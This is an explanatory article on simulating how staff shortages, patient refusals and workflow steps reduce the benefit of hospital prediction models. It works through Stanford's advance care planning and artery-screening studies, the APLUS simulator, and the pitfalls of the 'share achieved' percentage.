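On the General Medicine service at Stanford Hospital, admissions also vary from day to day, and many patients go home before a doctor has time to discuss their wishes for future care. Jung and colleagues simulated both problems in a July 2020 preprint and a 2021 journal article. They estimated that staff with time for one conversation a day would achieve just under half of the benefit the same model could bring if staff had unlimited time.

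### How the simulation worked

The model predicts whether a patient will die within a year of admission. The researchers trained it on Stanford's records of 97,683 admissions between 2010 and 2017. The patient died within a year in 17.6 per cent of these. The model uses the patient's age and gender, along with counts of each diagnosis, medication order and type of visit in the previous year.

The hospital wants to know which patients should have an advance care planning conversation, and death within a year is only a stand-in for that. So the researchers asked an experienced palliative care nurse to read the charts of newly admitted patients over two months in 2019, without seeing the model's predictions. For each patient, the nurse answered the "surprise question" of whether the patient's death in the next twelve months would be a surprise. If the answer was no, the patient counted as a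 case.

The nurse reviewed 191 charts, and the researchers could match 178 of them to records showing how long the patient stayed. The nurse answered no for 52 of those 178 patients (29.2 per cent). Measured against the nurse's answers, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 0.92).

The surprise question is not an especially good way to predict death. *Predictors of Mortality in Patients with Advanced Cancer* describes its accuracy as poor to reasonable, and gives a pooled figure of 78.6 per cent for patients with cancer. But it is a sensible label, because doctors on the General Medicine service already rely on a similar judgement when they decide whether to call in palliative care. With this label, a perfect model would agree with the nurse about every patient, which is easier than foreseeing every death. The hospital could get the same result without a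 model by paying the nurse to read every chart.

For each simulated day, the researchers drew the number of admissions from the hospital's real daily counts, which averaged 9.4. They picked that many patients at random from the 178, with repeats allowed, and counted the four outcomes at every possible cut-off. They simulated 5,000 days with no limits on staff or time. They then averaged the utilities at each cut-off, smoothed the results and took the highest value as the optimistic utility.

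### Where the dollar values came from

| Outcome | Average cost per patient | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| True positive | $28,613 | Cost of a false negative minus the net saving from a consultation |
| False negative | $37,085 | Spending after discharge under usual care in a trial |
| False positive | $14,970 | Cost of a true negative plus the cost of a consultation |
| True negative | $11,646 | Average yearly health spending per person in the US |

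The trial compared palliative care consultations with usual care. Patients who had usual care cost an average of $21,252 in the six months after leaving hospital, and patients who had a consultation cost $14,486. The consultation cost $1,911, which left a net saving of $4,855. The data were from 2002 and 2003, so Jung and colleagues multiplied the costs by 1.745 to allow for inflation, which raised the net saving to $8,472.

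The two versions of the study describe the $11,646 differently. The text of the preprint by Jung and colleagues says it is half the average yearly spending of patients in poor health, not the average for everyone. This doesn't affect the percentages, which depend only on the $8,472 that a useful conversation saves and the $3,324 that a needless one wastes.

The $8,472 is the weaker of the two figures. According to the trial's registry record, Kaiser Permanente's *Multidisciplinary Inpatient Palliative Care Intervention* (2006), each consultation involved a doctor, a nurse, a social worker and a spiritual counsellor. The team treated symptoms, gave emotional and spiritual support, and helped patients plan. A conversation with a busy hospital doctor may well save less.

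The record also gives a saving of $3,185 per patient, which is smaller than the one Jung and colleagues used. Adjusted for inflation in the same way, it would be about $5,560, and the treatment threshold would rise from 28 to 37 per cent. Treating everybody would then cost about $730 more per patient than treating nobody.

The trial otherwise suits the purpose well. It enrolled patients whose own doctors would not have been surprised if they died within a year, so its entry rule resembles the nurse's question. Survival was also about the same in both groups, which means the lower spending did not come from patients dying sooner.

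Later evidence on savings is mixed. *Evidence on the economic value of end-of-life and palliative care interventions* cites a review of palliative consultations in intensive care that found shorter stays and lower costs. But in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2024, making a consultation the default for some seriously ill patients did not shorten their stays. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that 43.9 per cent of those patients had a consultation, compared with 16.6 per cent under usual care, and that the average stay was about five days in both groups. This result does not directly contradict the $8,472, because the trial result concerns length of stay rather than spending after discharge.

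A study in cancer care is a closer match to the Stanford programme. *Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024) used data from a randomised trial at nine practices, in which an algorithm identified high-risk patients and prompted their doctors to talk to them. Penn LDI's *AI intervention reduced end of life spending for patients with cancer* gives the result in its title. The analysis covers only patients who died, so it supports the idea that prompted conversations can save money, but it can't be used to estimate the average saving across all patients a model correctly flags.

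### How much benefit each obstacle removed

Jung and colleagues first simulated three obstacles one at a time. Some patients refuse the conversation, often because they have declined one before. Doctors may have time for only a few conversations a day. Patients may also leave before the conversation is complete, since bringing the family together can take days and 57 per cent of stays last three days or less. To simulate early departures, the researchers drew a random completion time for each patient and counted the conversation as missed if it was longer than the patient's stay.

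They then combined the obstacles and added an outpatient service that could hold the conversation after the patient went home. In the combined scenario, 10 per cent of patients refuse, staff can hold three conversations a day, and each takes two days on average to complete.

| Scenario | Share achieved |
|---|---|
| 30% of patients refuse | Just under 75% |
| One conversation a day | Just under 50% |
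| Five conversations a day | Almost 100% |
| One day on average to complete | 92% |
| Two days on average | About 75% |
| Four days on average | 62.5% |
| Combined obstacles, no outpatient service | About 65% |
| Combined obstacles, outpatient service reaches half of those missed | 76% |
| Combined obstacles, outpatient service reaches all of those missed | 90.5% |

The outpatient service cannot recover the whole benefit because patients who refused in hospital do not get a second offer.

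The result for refusals is a few points too high. If 30 per cent of correctly flagged patients refuse, the savings fall by 30 per cent at every cut-off, but the cost of needless conversations stays the same, so the share achieved cannot exceed 70 per cent. By the same reasoning, the 90.5 per cent should be no higher than 90. Chance differences between simulated runs may explain both results, and if so, a gap of a few points between any two rows could also be due to chance.

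### Another inpatient conversation or an outpatient service

Stanford had two realistic ways to improve on these figures. It could make time for more conversations on the ward or set up an outpatient service. The hospital has little control over refusals, and keeping patients in the hospital just to finish a conversation would be unreasonable.

Jung and colleagues compared expanding inpatient capacity with adding an outpatient service by simulating 5,000 days for each combination of inpatient capacity, from one to five conversations a day, and outpatient success rate. At every starting capacity, an outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients saved more than adding one inpatient conversation a day did. Nigam Shah told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that without the study the hospital might simply have expanded its inpatient capacity.

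Each extra inpatient place soon adds little because it helps only on days when all the others are full. It also can't help a patient who has already gone home. But the comparison favours the outpatient service in one respect, because the simulation gives every missed patient the same chance of an outpatient conversation, however many there are. It therefore compares one more inpatient place with a clinic that has unlimited places. The simulation also leaves out the costs of setting up and running each option, which the researchers expected to differ considerably.

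Stanford's hospital doctors later used a 12-month mortality model for advance care planning. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes how they shared its predictions with the whole clinical team, after key staff had trained with a structured guide to care planning conversations. The percentages above come from the simulated days, not from that programme.

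### The percentages in dollars

Jung and colleagues report an average cost for only one policy, the optimistic case, at $17,701 per patient. The other costs in the next table are approximate, calculated from the four utilities and the share of patients who were cases (29.2 per cent).

| Policy | Cost per patient | Saving over treat none | Share of optimistic saving | Share of perfect saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
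| Treat none | $19,074 | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| Treat all | $18,954 | $120 | 9% | 5% |
| Model, every flag acted on | $17,701 | $1,373 | 100% | 56% |
| Perfect prediction | $16,600 | $2,474 | 180% | 100% |

With one conversation a day, the hospital achieves just under half of the optimistic saving, or a little less than $690 per patient admitted. In the combined scenario without an outpatient service, it achieves about 65 per cent of the optimistic saving. The optimistic saving is itself 56 per cent of what perfect prediction would save, so the hospital achieves about 36 per cent of the saving from perfect prediction.

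These figures also put a rough limit on what an outpatient service is worth. At 9.4 admissions a day, raising the share achieved from 65 to 76 per cent would save about $0.5 million a year, and raising it to 90.5 per cent would save about $1.2 million. The utilities already include the cost of each conversation, so these savings would need to cover only the other costs of setting up and running the service.

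Treating everybody saves only $120 because the event rate, 29.2 per cent, is so close to the treatment threshold of 28 per cent. Even that saving is uncertain. If the nurse had answered no for 50 of the 178 patients instead of 52, treating everybody would have cost slightly more than treating nobody. The closeness of the two rates also favours the model, which might add less at a hospital with many more or many fewer suitable patients.

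### Only suitable patients use up the places

To simulate a limit of three conversations a day, Jung and colleagues capped the number of true positives at three and counted any beyond that as false negatives. They did not cap false positives, so every patient the model flags by mistake gets a conversation, at a cost of $3,324, without using up one of the three places. The preprint and the journal article both use this rule.

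In the invented example, the same rule would remove the shortage. The model flags 80 cases and 120 non-cases, and the hospital has 100 places, so all 80 cases would fit. The share achieved would be 100 per cent instead of 50, even though staff would be treating 200 patients in 100 places. With only 10 places, the rule would understate the benefit. It would count 10 treated cases and all 120 non-cases, for a loss of 20 units, whereas choosing 10 flagged patients at random would gain 34 on average.

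A rough calculation suggests how much this matters at Stanford. If the best cut-off finds 70 per cent of suitable patients, the model would have to raise about 1.9 correct flags and 1 mistaken flag a day to produce the optimistic saving of $1,373 per patient. If both kinds of flag arrive at random and staff have time for three conversations a day, about 87 per cent of the possible benefit is achieved under the study's rule. If mistaken flags also took up conversations, and staff chose among the flagged patients at random, the share would be about 78 per cent.

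The rule also affects how much capacity the hospital seems to need. Jung and colleagues explain the small benefit of a fifth daily conversation by saying that there are few days when four or more patients need one. Yet with 9.4 admissions a day, of which 29.2 per cent are suitable, four or more suitable patients would arrive on about 30 per cent of days. The explanation is more plausible if it counts only suitable patients whom the model flags, and less so if mistaken flags also take up places. Elsewhere in the article, they plot the total number of flagged patients, including mistaken flags, against the saving per patient, and conclude that a capacity of three a day is well short of what the best cut-off would require.

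### A new cut-off for every scenario

The researchers also chose the best cut-off separately for each scenario. When staff have time for only one conversation a day, a stricter cut-off avoids many needless conversations, so the reported share is higher than a hospital would achieve if it kept the same cut-off. In the rough calculation above, keeping the cut-off that finds 70 per cent of suitable patients would give a share of about 30 per cent at one conversation a day, compared with the reported share of just under 50 per cent.

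Moving the cut-off is a sensible response to a shortage, so this is a fair way to estimate what a well-run hospital could do. But the hospital would have to notice the shortage and adjust. It would also need local data to find the right cut-off, because the model predicts death, whereas the nurse judged whether patients were suitable for a conversation. A 28 per cent predicted risk of death does not mean a 28 per cent chance of being suitable. The researchers picked each cut-off using the same 178 patients on whom they scored it, which probably makes all the savings look somewhat larger than they would be for new patients.

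### What if the aim is not to save money?

Jung and colleagues report fractions instead of dollars, but their results depend on the assumption that a needless conversation does 39 per cent as much harm as a useful one does good ($3,324 divided by $8,472). Patients might weigh the harm and good very differently. If a needless conversation did no harm, the best policy would be to talk to everybody, and the hospital would not need a model. If it caused serious distress, the best cut-off would be much stricter, and a capacity of one or two conversations a day might be enough. The researchers recognise that different utilities could change which obstacle matters most, and they tested how the results changed when they varied each cost by 10 per cent.

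### The same problem in Quebec, measured from usual care

Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, did not use dollar values. They studied a hospital network in Sherbrooke, Quebec, that wanted more doctors to discuss the goals of care with patients near the end of life. They used code status orders, which record whether a patient wants resuscitation, as evidence of a discussion. Their cases were patients who died within a year of admission.

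The two studies differ most in their baseline. Jung and colleagues measured from treating nobody, which they describe as the situation before the model. Taseen and Ethier measured from what doctors were already doing. Of 3,773 admissions of patients who died within a year, 2,599 (69 per cent) already had an order, so an alert could help only with the remaining 1,174.

The researchers compared four models, setting each cut-off so that the model raised an alert for 10 per cent of admissions, or about six a day. Limiting alerts reflects staff time more realistically than capping true positives, since a mistaken alert counts towards the limit as much as a correct one. They assumed that every alert would lead to a discussion, and that patients without an alert would get the care they had actually received.

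| Model | AUROC | Rise in share of cases with an order | Alerts per additional case | Net benefit compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, including diagnoses | 0.85 | 10.7 points | 5.4 | 0.0099 |
| Same method without diagnoses | 0.80 | 6.9 points | 8.4 | 0.0020 |
| mHOMR, an existing model from Ontario | 0.79 | 5.5 points | 10.7 | −0.0011 |
| Same method with four variables | 0.77 | 5.4 points | 10.9 | −0.0025 |

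Part of each rise comes from sending alerts at all, regardless of which patients the model picks. If every alert leads to a discussion, alerts for a random tenth of patients would reach about 117 of the 1,174 cases without an order. That would be a rise of 3.1 points, more than half of what the weakest model achieved. To show this effect, Taseen and Ethier included a model that raises alerts at random.

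Only two of the four models had a higher net benefit than usual care, but this result depends on an unusual choice of weight for needless discussions. Doctors had written 2,599 orders for patients who died within a year and 5,049 for patients who did not. Taseen and Ethier took the ratio, 0.515, as a sign of how doctors weigh a needless discussion against a useful one. With that weight, the existing orders have a net benefit of zero, the same as writing no orders. Doctors presumably think their discussions do more good than harm, in which case the weight should be lower. At 0.39, the ratio of the two Stanford dollar figures, all four models would do better than usual care, although the weakest would be only barely better.

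The choice of baseline matters more. The full model had an AUROC of 0.85 at both of the network's sites, but it took 4.4 alerts to reach each additional case at the first site and 11 at the second. Doctors were already writing orders for 62 per cent of cases at the first site and 81 per cent at the second. The four-variable model did far worse at the second site, where only 4 of its 456 alerts in a year were for cases without an existing order.

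Across both sites, about 1,390 of the full model's 2,204 alerts were for patients who died within a year, but about 990 of those patients already had an order. If the model were compared with treating nobody, it would get credit for all 1,390, although it could have changed the outcome for only about 400. Some doctors at Stanford were presumably also having advance care planning conversations without a model, so the saving of $1,373 per patient probably overestimates what the model would add. The percentages may be less affected, because existing conversations would reduce both the achieved and the optimistic saving.

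## How is the share computed when patients pass through several bottlenecks?

In the advance care planning study, every patient waited for one thing, a conversation. Screening for peripheral artery disease can lose patients at several steps, from the alert to the specialist's appointment. A limit at one step changes how many patients reach the next, so an analyst can't calculate the share achieved by considering each limit separately.

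In *APLUS*, Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues (2023) introduced a general simulator for workflows like this and used it to evaluate artery-disease screening at Stanford Health Care. They argue that few models have improved patient care largely because developers evaluate them without considering the surrounding workflow. The software, APLUS ML, is free to download and would work for any process in which a model makes decisions about a stream of cases, though its two worked examples, the artery-disease screening and a replication of the advance care planning study, are both medical.

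### States, resources and a clock

The analyst describes the workflow as a set of *states*, which are the points a patient can reach, and *transitions*, which lead from one state to another. In the artery example, a patient starts by visiting the clinic and ends up untreated, on medication or in surgery. According to APLUS ML's *API Reference*, the software checks the conditions on the transitions in order, such as whether the patient's predicted risk is at least 0.5, and takes the first transition whose condition is true. If none is true, it chooses a transition at random, using probabilities the analyst has set, such as an 80 per cent chance that the doctor reads an alert.

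Some transitions use up a *resource*, such as one of the specialist's appointments. The analyst sets how much of the resource is available at the start, how often it refills, and the maximum. In the artery example, the specialist has two appointments a day and the maximum is also two, so unused appointments do not carry over to later days. If several patients want the last appointment, the software ranks them by a property the analyst chooses, such as predicted risk or a random number.

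The simulation advances one day at a time. Patients without an appointment try again the next day, and after 30 days they give up and go untreated.

Any state or transition can have a utility, though in the artery example only the three end states do. The software adds up the utilities along each patient's path and averages the totals over all patients. If the conditions for two utilities are both true, it counts both, so an analyst who writes overlapping conditions will count some benefits twice.

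APLUS ML reports that a run with 15,000 patients takes about three seconds. The analyst can therefore repeat the simulation for many cut-offs and staffing levels, and for treat none, treat all, perfect prediction and the optimistic case.

In this workflow, "treat all" means sending an alert about every patient. Each patient still needs a test before getting any treatment, so treat all can have a much higher utility than giving everybody medication. The tutorial code also runs treat all under each set of limits, so the comparison accounts for the shortage of appointments.

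### The simulated patients

The APLUS tutorial uses 4,452 patients with known diagnoses and existing predictions of artery disease risk from three models. The deep learning model had an AUROC of 0.96, the random forest 0.91 and the logistic regression 0.81. For each of 500 days, the software draws the number of visits from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 35, then picks that many patients at random, with repeats allowed. This gives about 17,500 visits, so each patient's record appears about four times on average, each time as a new patient.

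The test in the workflow is the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure at the ankle with blood pressure in the arm. A low value suggests narrowed arteries. The researchers assumed normally distributed values instead of using measured ones, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for patients with the disease, and a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.11 for everyone else.

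The utilities are quality-of-life weights, which the researchers chose by combining published estimates with advice from clinicians.

| | Untreated | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No artery disease | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Moderate disease | 0.85 | 0.90 | No value |
| Severe disease | 0.60 | No value | 0.68 |

According to this table, a severe case gains 0.08 from surgery and a moderate case gains 0.05 from medication. However, some patients gain far more in the tutorial code. An untreated patient with an index below 0.55 scores 0.60, because the researchers assume that such a patient will eventually need surgery. The specialist operates only if the index is below 0.45 and otherwise prescribes medication, which gives anybody with the disease a score of 0.90. A patient with an index of 0.50 therefore gains 0.30 from medication.

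Only about 16 per cent of cases fall between 0.45 and 0.55, but under the assumed distribution they account for more than half of the whole workflow's possible benefit. Prompt medication may well help these patients most in reality too. But the assumption makes the share achieved depend heavily on whether they get an appointment, and the models predict who has the disease rather than who would gain most from treatment.

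### Following a week's patients through the workflow

In the tutorial's default settings for the doctor-driven workflow, the doctor reads 80 per cent of alerts and orders the test for 95 per cent of the patients concerned. The doctor prescribes medication if the index is between 0.8 and 0.9 and refers the patient to the specialist if it is below 0.8. Eighty per cent of referred patients arrange an appointment. The specialist sees two patients a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and always recognises patients who do not have the disease.

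To see roughly how these limits combine, suppose that a tenth of the clinic's patients have artery disease and that the model flags exactly those patients. Stanford's team planned to use the same proportion in the model's training data, to match how common the disease is. The next table ignores chance variation from week to week.

| Step | Cases remaining per week |
|---|---|
| Visit the clinic | 24.5 |
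| Doctor reads the alert | 19.6 |
| Doctor orders the test | 18.6 |
| Index is low enough for a referral | 15.7 |
| Patient arranges an appointment | 12.5 |
| Specialist has a place | 6.0 |

The doctor also treats about two milder cases a week without a referral. Multiplying the number of patients in each group by the gain per patient gives a total of 0.71 units a week. Without limits, the total would be 2.22 units, so the share achieved is 32 per cent.

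| Change to the workflow | Share achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Doctors read every alert | 33% |
| Specialist works seven days a week | 62% |
| Both | 70% |

Getting doctors to read every alert raises the share by eight points if the specialist works every day, but barely helps if the specialist has only six places a week, because then it mostly lengthens the queue.

Estimating the share separately for each limit and multiplying the results also gives the wrong answer. The workflow would achieve 80 per cent of the possible benefit if the only problem were that doctors miss a fifth of alerts, and 33 per cent if it were the specialist's six places. Multiplying these gives 27 per cent, but the share with both limits is 32 per cent. Many of the patients whose alerts doctors miss would not have got an appointment anyway, so multiplying counts their loss twice.

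### How many patients should nurses test?

The alternative is a nurse-driven workflow. A central team of nurses can test up to a fixed number of patients a day and refers them directly to the specialist. In *ranked screening*, the nurses test the patients with the highest predicted risks. In *thresholded screening*, they choose at random among the patients whose predicted risk reaches the cut-off.

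Callahan and colleagues give the example of a Stanford assessment of the screening programme, with confidential figures removed. When the specialist could see two patients a day, the benefit stopped rising once the nurses could test about three a day. Callahan and colleagues conclude that a manager could comfortably staff the team for three patients a day, however many the model flags.

The deep learning model did best in the nurse-driven workflow, but under thresholded screening its advantage became negligible once the nurses could test more than three patients. Under ranked screening, the three models performed similarly. This is plausible if about 3.5 of each day's 35 patients have the disease, because the nurses then need only a few likely cases from the top of the list to fill the specialist's two places, and even the weakest model may identify that many.

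The choice of model mattered more in the doctor-driven workflow. With two specialist places a day, the deep learning model achieved more than treat all only when doctors read more than 40 per cent of alerts. Callahan and colleagues explain that when doctors read more alerts, they refer more patients than the specialist can see, so referring the right ones matters more.

A second reason is that the researchers kept the model's cut-off at 0.5. A cut-off of 0 flags everybody, so a model with the best cut-off can't do worse than treat all, apart from chance differences between runs. When doctors miss most alerts, the specialist has places to spare, so it would make sense to flag more people. The result therefore shows that 0.5 is a poor cut-off when doctors read few alerts, not that the hospital would be better off without the model.

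A treatment threshold of 0.5 is probably far too high whenever the specialist has enough places. Flagging a healthy patient does little harm in this simulation because the test comes before any treatment. Under the assumed test results, fewer than 4 per cent of healthy patients who took the test would get needless medication, at a loss of 0.05 each. The average loss is about 0.002 per healthy patient tested, compared with an average gain of about 0.09 per case, so the treatment threshold is around 2 per cent. It would be higher if the simulation also counted a loss for the test itself.

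### When nurses do better than alerts

Clinicians at Stanford mainly wanted to know how many patients nurses would have to screen to match the alerts. Callahan and colleagues compared the two workflows using the deep learning model. Nurses screened patients in ranked order, alerts used a cut-off of 0.5, and specialists had five places a day. Alerts did better when doctors read most of them, while nurse screening did better when nurses had high capacity or doctors ignored most alerts. Even a small team of nurses did comparatively well if doctors ignored enough alerts.

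The nurses should do about as well as the alerts if they test as many patients as the alerts would lead doctors to test. Suppose the model raises 3.5 alerts a day and doctors order the test for 95 per cent of the patients whose alerts they read. If doctors read 80 per cent of alerts, they will order about 2.7 tests a day, so the nurses would have to test about three patients a day to do as well. The APLUS tutorial cites studies in which doctors overrode as many as 96 per cent of alerts. At that rate, the alerts would lead to about one test a week, and nurses who tested only one patient a day would do much better.

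The comparison favours the nurses in two ways. The researchers assume that nurses never ignore a prediction, though they acknowledge that nurses may tire of predictions as doctors do. The utilities also cover only patients' quality of life, so they leave out the nurses' salaries. A hospital would still have to decide whether the extra benefit was worth the cost of the team.

### What counts as 100 per cent in the code

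The APLUS tutorial describes the optimistic case as one with no workflow constraints or resource limits. But the code for the doctor-driven workflow runs a scenario labelled "optimistic", deletes the results, and then gives the same label to the scenario in which doctors read every alert. It does this whether specialist places are unlimited, limited to two a day or limited to five a day.

The change probably makes little difference when places are unlimited. With two or five places, 100 per cent becomes the most the workflow can achieve with the existing specialist. The following table applies both definitions to the rough weekly calculation.

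| Meaning of 100 per cent | Benefit at 100 per cent | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No limits at all | 2.22 | 32% |
| Doctors read every alert, specialist has six places a week | 0.74 | 96% |

A manager who saw only the 96 per cent figure would think the workflow was close to its best, even though the specialist turns away more than half of the patients who want an appointment. The figure is a valid measure of how much benefit is lost because doctors don't read alerts, if the hospital can't hire another specialist, but it doesn't measure how much is lost because there are too few appointments. The charts for two and five places a day also both go up to 100 per cent, although the workflow with five places should do more good.

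The tutorial code does not necessarily affect the published findings. According to APLUS ML, the tutorial runs on synthetic patients, while the figures in the journal article came from a separate notebook that uses Stanford records.

All models in a chart share one ceiling. The APLUS plotting code finds the highest average utility among the rows labelled "optimistic" and uses it to calculate every percentage. Suppose one hospital tested both the invented model, which gains 680 units without limits, and a weaker one that gains 340. In the optimistic case, they would score 100 and 50 per cent with the shared ceiling, whereas both would score 100 per cent if each had its own.

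A common ceiling makes the models comparable, but a low percentage can then result from a poor model as well as from a shortage of staff. The "treat all" row can also set the ceiling, so if alerting on every patient does the most good when there are no limits, no model will reach 100 per cent. This could easily happen in the artery example, where flagging healthy patients does little harm and the models use a cut-off of 0.5.

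The example assessment from Callahan and colleagues defines the optimistic case in another way. It states that every model should score 100 per cent there, because every patient goes to the specialist for screening. The ceiling would then be what treating everyone achieves without limits, regardless of the model's predictions. The tutorial code doesn't guarantee this result, because a model that misses cases at a cut-off of 0.5 still misses them when the specialist has unlimited time.

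Perfect prediction would be a clearer common ceiling. The tutorial code runs it but leaves it out of the charts.

### From the simulation to a decision

At Stanford, the simulation is part of an assessment that Callahan and colleagues call FURM, for fair, useful and reliable AI models. The first stage also includes a financial projection and an ethical review based on interviews. An executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders then decides which projects should continue. The second stage is for planning how to deploy the model, and the third is for planning how to monitor it and measure its effects.

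By the time of the paper, the team had completed first-stage assessments of six proposed uses of AI, and two had moved towards implementation.

| Proposed use | Patients affected per year | Financially sustainable without outside support | Moved towards implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving records and billing codes for inpatients | About 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in the heart's arteries from existing scans | About 5,800 | Yes | No |
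| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | No | No |
| Screening for peripheral artery disease | About 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | No | No |
| Screening emergency patients for a severe type of heart attack | About 150 | No | No |

The team did not recommend the heart-attack tool because its costs would be relatively high for the few patients it would reach. The share achieved doesn't reflect this problem, since it would be the same for 150 patients as for 35,000. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one model into a workflow costs more than $200,000. Spread over the patients affected in a year, that is at least $1,300 per patient for the heart-attack tool, about $140 for the artery screening and less than $6 for the billing tool.

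The programme for cancer patients was too expensive for a similar reason. It would have needed full-time nurses to contact patients with only three types of cancer, though the team noted that including other types could change the result. In the financial projections, the sepsis programme appeared to need outside money when the costs of missed cases were weighed against the benefits of finding others.

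In the simulation of artery screening, testing a healthy patient brings no benefit and occasionally leads to needless medication. In the financial projection, however, such tests would provide a large part of the hospital's margin, because the hospital gets paid for them. The example assessment warns that insurers might object. A hospital that considered only its own income could therefore prefer a cut-off that was too low for patients and insurers.

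The simulation did not settle which model to use either. Deep learning did best in the first stage, but the plan in the second-stage report was to use a random forest. The proposed programme used alerts to doctors, and the models had differed clearly in the simulation of that workflow. The choice of model would have made little difference in the nurse-driven workflow with ranked screening.

Some AI systems don't need a simulation of this kind. When the hospital considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team decided it didn't need to estimate usefulness or project finances, and assessed only the ethical issues. The system does not flag patients for a limited number of places, so the share of possible benefit achieved would have had no obvious meaning.

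### Finding undiagnosed Ehlers-Danlos syndrome

Researchers at three other US institutions plan to use the simulator for their model of hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos syndrome. Patients wait an average of 22.1 years for a diagnosis, according to *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, the study protocol published in August 2026. The model will flag patients whose records suggest that a clinician should examine them, but it will not diagnose anyone.

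The main limit is the number of new patients the specialist clinic can see. The researchers will vary it from 10 to 100 a month to find the level at which it stops being the bottleneck. They will compare the results with treating nobody and with an optimistic case. They expect to have an estimate by the second quarter of 2027.

They plan to find the cut-off with the highest average utility, then keep it fixed while they vary the clinic's capacity. This could make a small clinic look less useful than it could be, because a clinic short of places can do better by raising its cut-off, as the invented hospital did.

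Choosing the utilities will be harder than in the artery example. A correctly flagged patient will count as a benefit in proportion to the years of delay avoided, and a missed patient will count as a loss because the delay continues. If both values include the same years, the simulation will count them twice. For example, if a flag would bring a diagnosis forward by five years, and finding the patient scores 5 while missing the patient scores −5, the difference is 10 units for five years. A needless appointment would then carry half the intended weight, and the simulation would be biased towards flagging too many people. Scoring a missed patient as zero would avoid this. The researchers have not yet fixed the values and plan to report results for a range of them.

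Measuring the delay is also a problem. The protocol calculates the years saved by subtracting the date of the simulated flag from the date of the actual diagnosis. This works for patients who were eventually diagnosed, but the programme is meant to find people who never have been. For them, the researchers will have to assume when a diagnosis would otherwise have come. If they use only diagnosed patients, they will leave out the people who may have the most to gain.

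The team will run the simulation only if at least 25 per cent of the patients in the highest-risk fifth turn out to need an examination. At exactly 25 per cent, the clinic would do three needless examinations for each useful one. That would be a good use of its time if a useful examination typically saved a patient years of waiting, and a model that failed the 25 per cent test could still do well in the simulation.

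## When does the percentage mislead?

The Ehlers-Danlos protocol describes a planned study that will vary the size of a clinic while keeping the model, the cut-off and the patients the same. The share achieved works well here because its denominator, the optimistic gain, is the same for every clinic size, so the size with the highest percentage also does the most good. The percentage misleads mostly when people compare percentages with different denominators, or when the denominator is close to zero.

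### A better model with a lower score

Suppose the invented hospital is choosing between its existing model and a weaker one, and a fifth of flagged patients decline treatment. The existing model flags 200 patients, of whom 160 accept, so the staff can still fill all 100 places. They gain 340 units out of a possible 680, as before. The weaker model flags only 95 patients, including 45 cases, and treating them all would gain 45 × 10 − 50 = 400 units. After refusals, the staff treat 36 cases and 40 non-cases, which gains 320 units.

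A hospital that replaced the weaker model with the better one would gain 20 more units and help its patients, but its percentage would fall from 80 to 50. The weaker model scores higher because it flags so few patients that the staff have room for everyone who accepts.

A manager could also raise the percentage by flagging fewer people. If the model flagged only the ten patients at highest risk, nine of them cases, and all ten accepted, the hospital would gain 89 of a possible 89 units, or 100 per cent. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the optimistic gain at the best cut-off for a hospital without limits. The hospital could gain 680 units with the same model at that cut-off, so 89 units would be only 13 per cent.

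Dividing both models' gains by the same number fixes both problems. Divided by 680, the gains are 50 and 47 per cent, which puts the models in the right order. The charts in APLUS use a shared ceiling, but each model's score then depends on which other models are in the chart. Adding a third model that could gain 850 units would lower the first two scores to 40 and 38 per cent, even though nothing at the hospital had changed. Dividing by the 1,000 units that perfect prediction would gain gives 34 and 32 per cent, whatever other models the analyst includes.

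### Dividing by almost nothing

The software that picks 200 patients at random could gain only 20 units, or 10 with 100 places. It achieves 50 per cent, the same share as the real model. But suppose the analyst's estimate of each gain could be wrong by 10 units either way.

| | True gains | Lowest possible estimate | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 340 of 680 | 330 of 690 (48%) | 350 of 670 (52%) |
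| Random selection | 10 of 20 | 0 of 30 (0%) | 20 of 10 (200%) |

An error that hardly matters for a useful model makes the percentage meaningless for a useless one.

If the optimistic gain is negative, the percentage misleads because more harmful workflows score higher. Suppose a model flags 120 patients, only 10 of them cases, and acting on every flag would lose 10 units. If staff reach 75 of these patients, including 5 cases, the workflow loses 20 units. The share achieved is then −20 ÷ −10 = 2, or 200 per cent. A workflow that lost only 5 units would score 50 per cent, and one that gained 10 units would score −100 per cent.

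The analyst can spot this before dividing. By Hoessly's first check, the optimistic gain is negative whenever the event rate among flagged patients is below the treatment threshold. Here that rate is 8.3 per cent and the threshold is 9.1 per cent. Taking the optimistic gain at the best cut-off rules out a negative value, since a cut-off that flags nobody gains zero, but the gain could still be very small. If its margin of error includes zero, it is better to report the gains and leave out the percentage.

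Dividing can also bias a score when the denominator is not especially small. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, examines skill scores, which forecasters calculate as the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would bring. In one example, two forecasters make errors of the same typical size, so the skill score of one relative to the other should be zero. With N forecasts and squared errors, however, its average value is

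1 − N ÷ (N − 2)

or −25 per cent with 10 forecasts and about −4 per cent with 50. Whichever forecaster serves as the reference appears to be better. The plain difference between their average errors has no such bias, and Wheatcroft recommends reporting that instead.

The share achieved is a different ratio, so the size of its bias would be different. Both biases arise because the average of many noisy ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. An analyst who wants to know whether one workflow beats another should therefore test the difference between their gains.

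### Scoring more than 100 per cent

A staff shortage can increase the total gain if the cut-off is too low. Suppose the invented hospital lowered its cut-off until the model flagged 600 patients, 95 of them cases. Acting on every flag would gain 95 × 10 − 505 = 445 units. But the staff have only 100 places, which they give to the patients at highest risk. Of these patients, 60 are cases, so the gain is 60 × 10 − 40 = 560 units. The share achieved is 560 ÷ 445, or 126 per cent.

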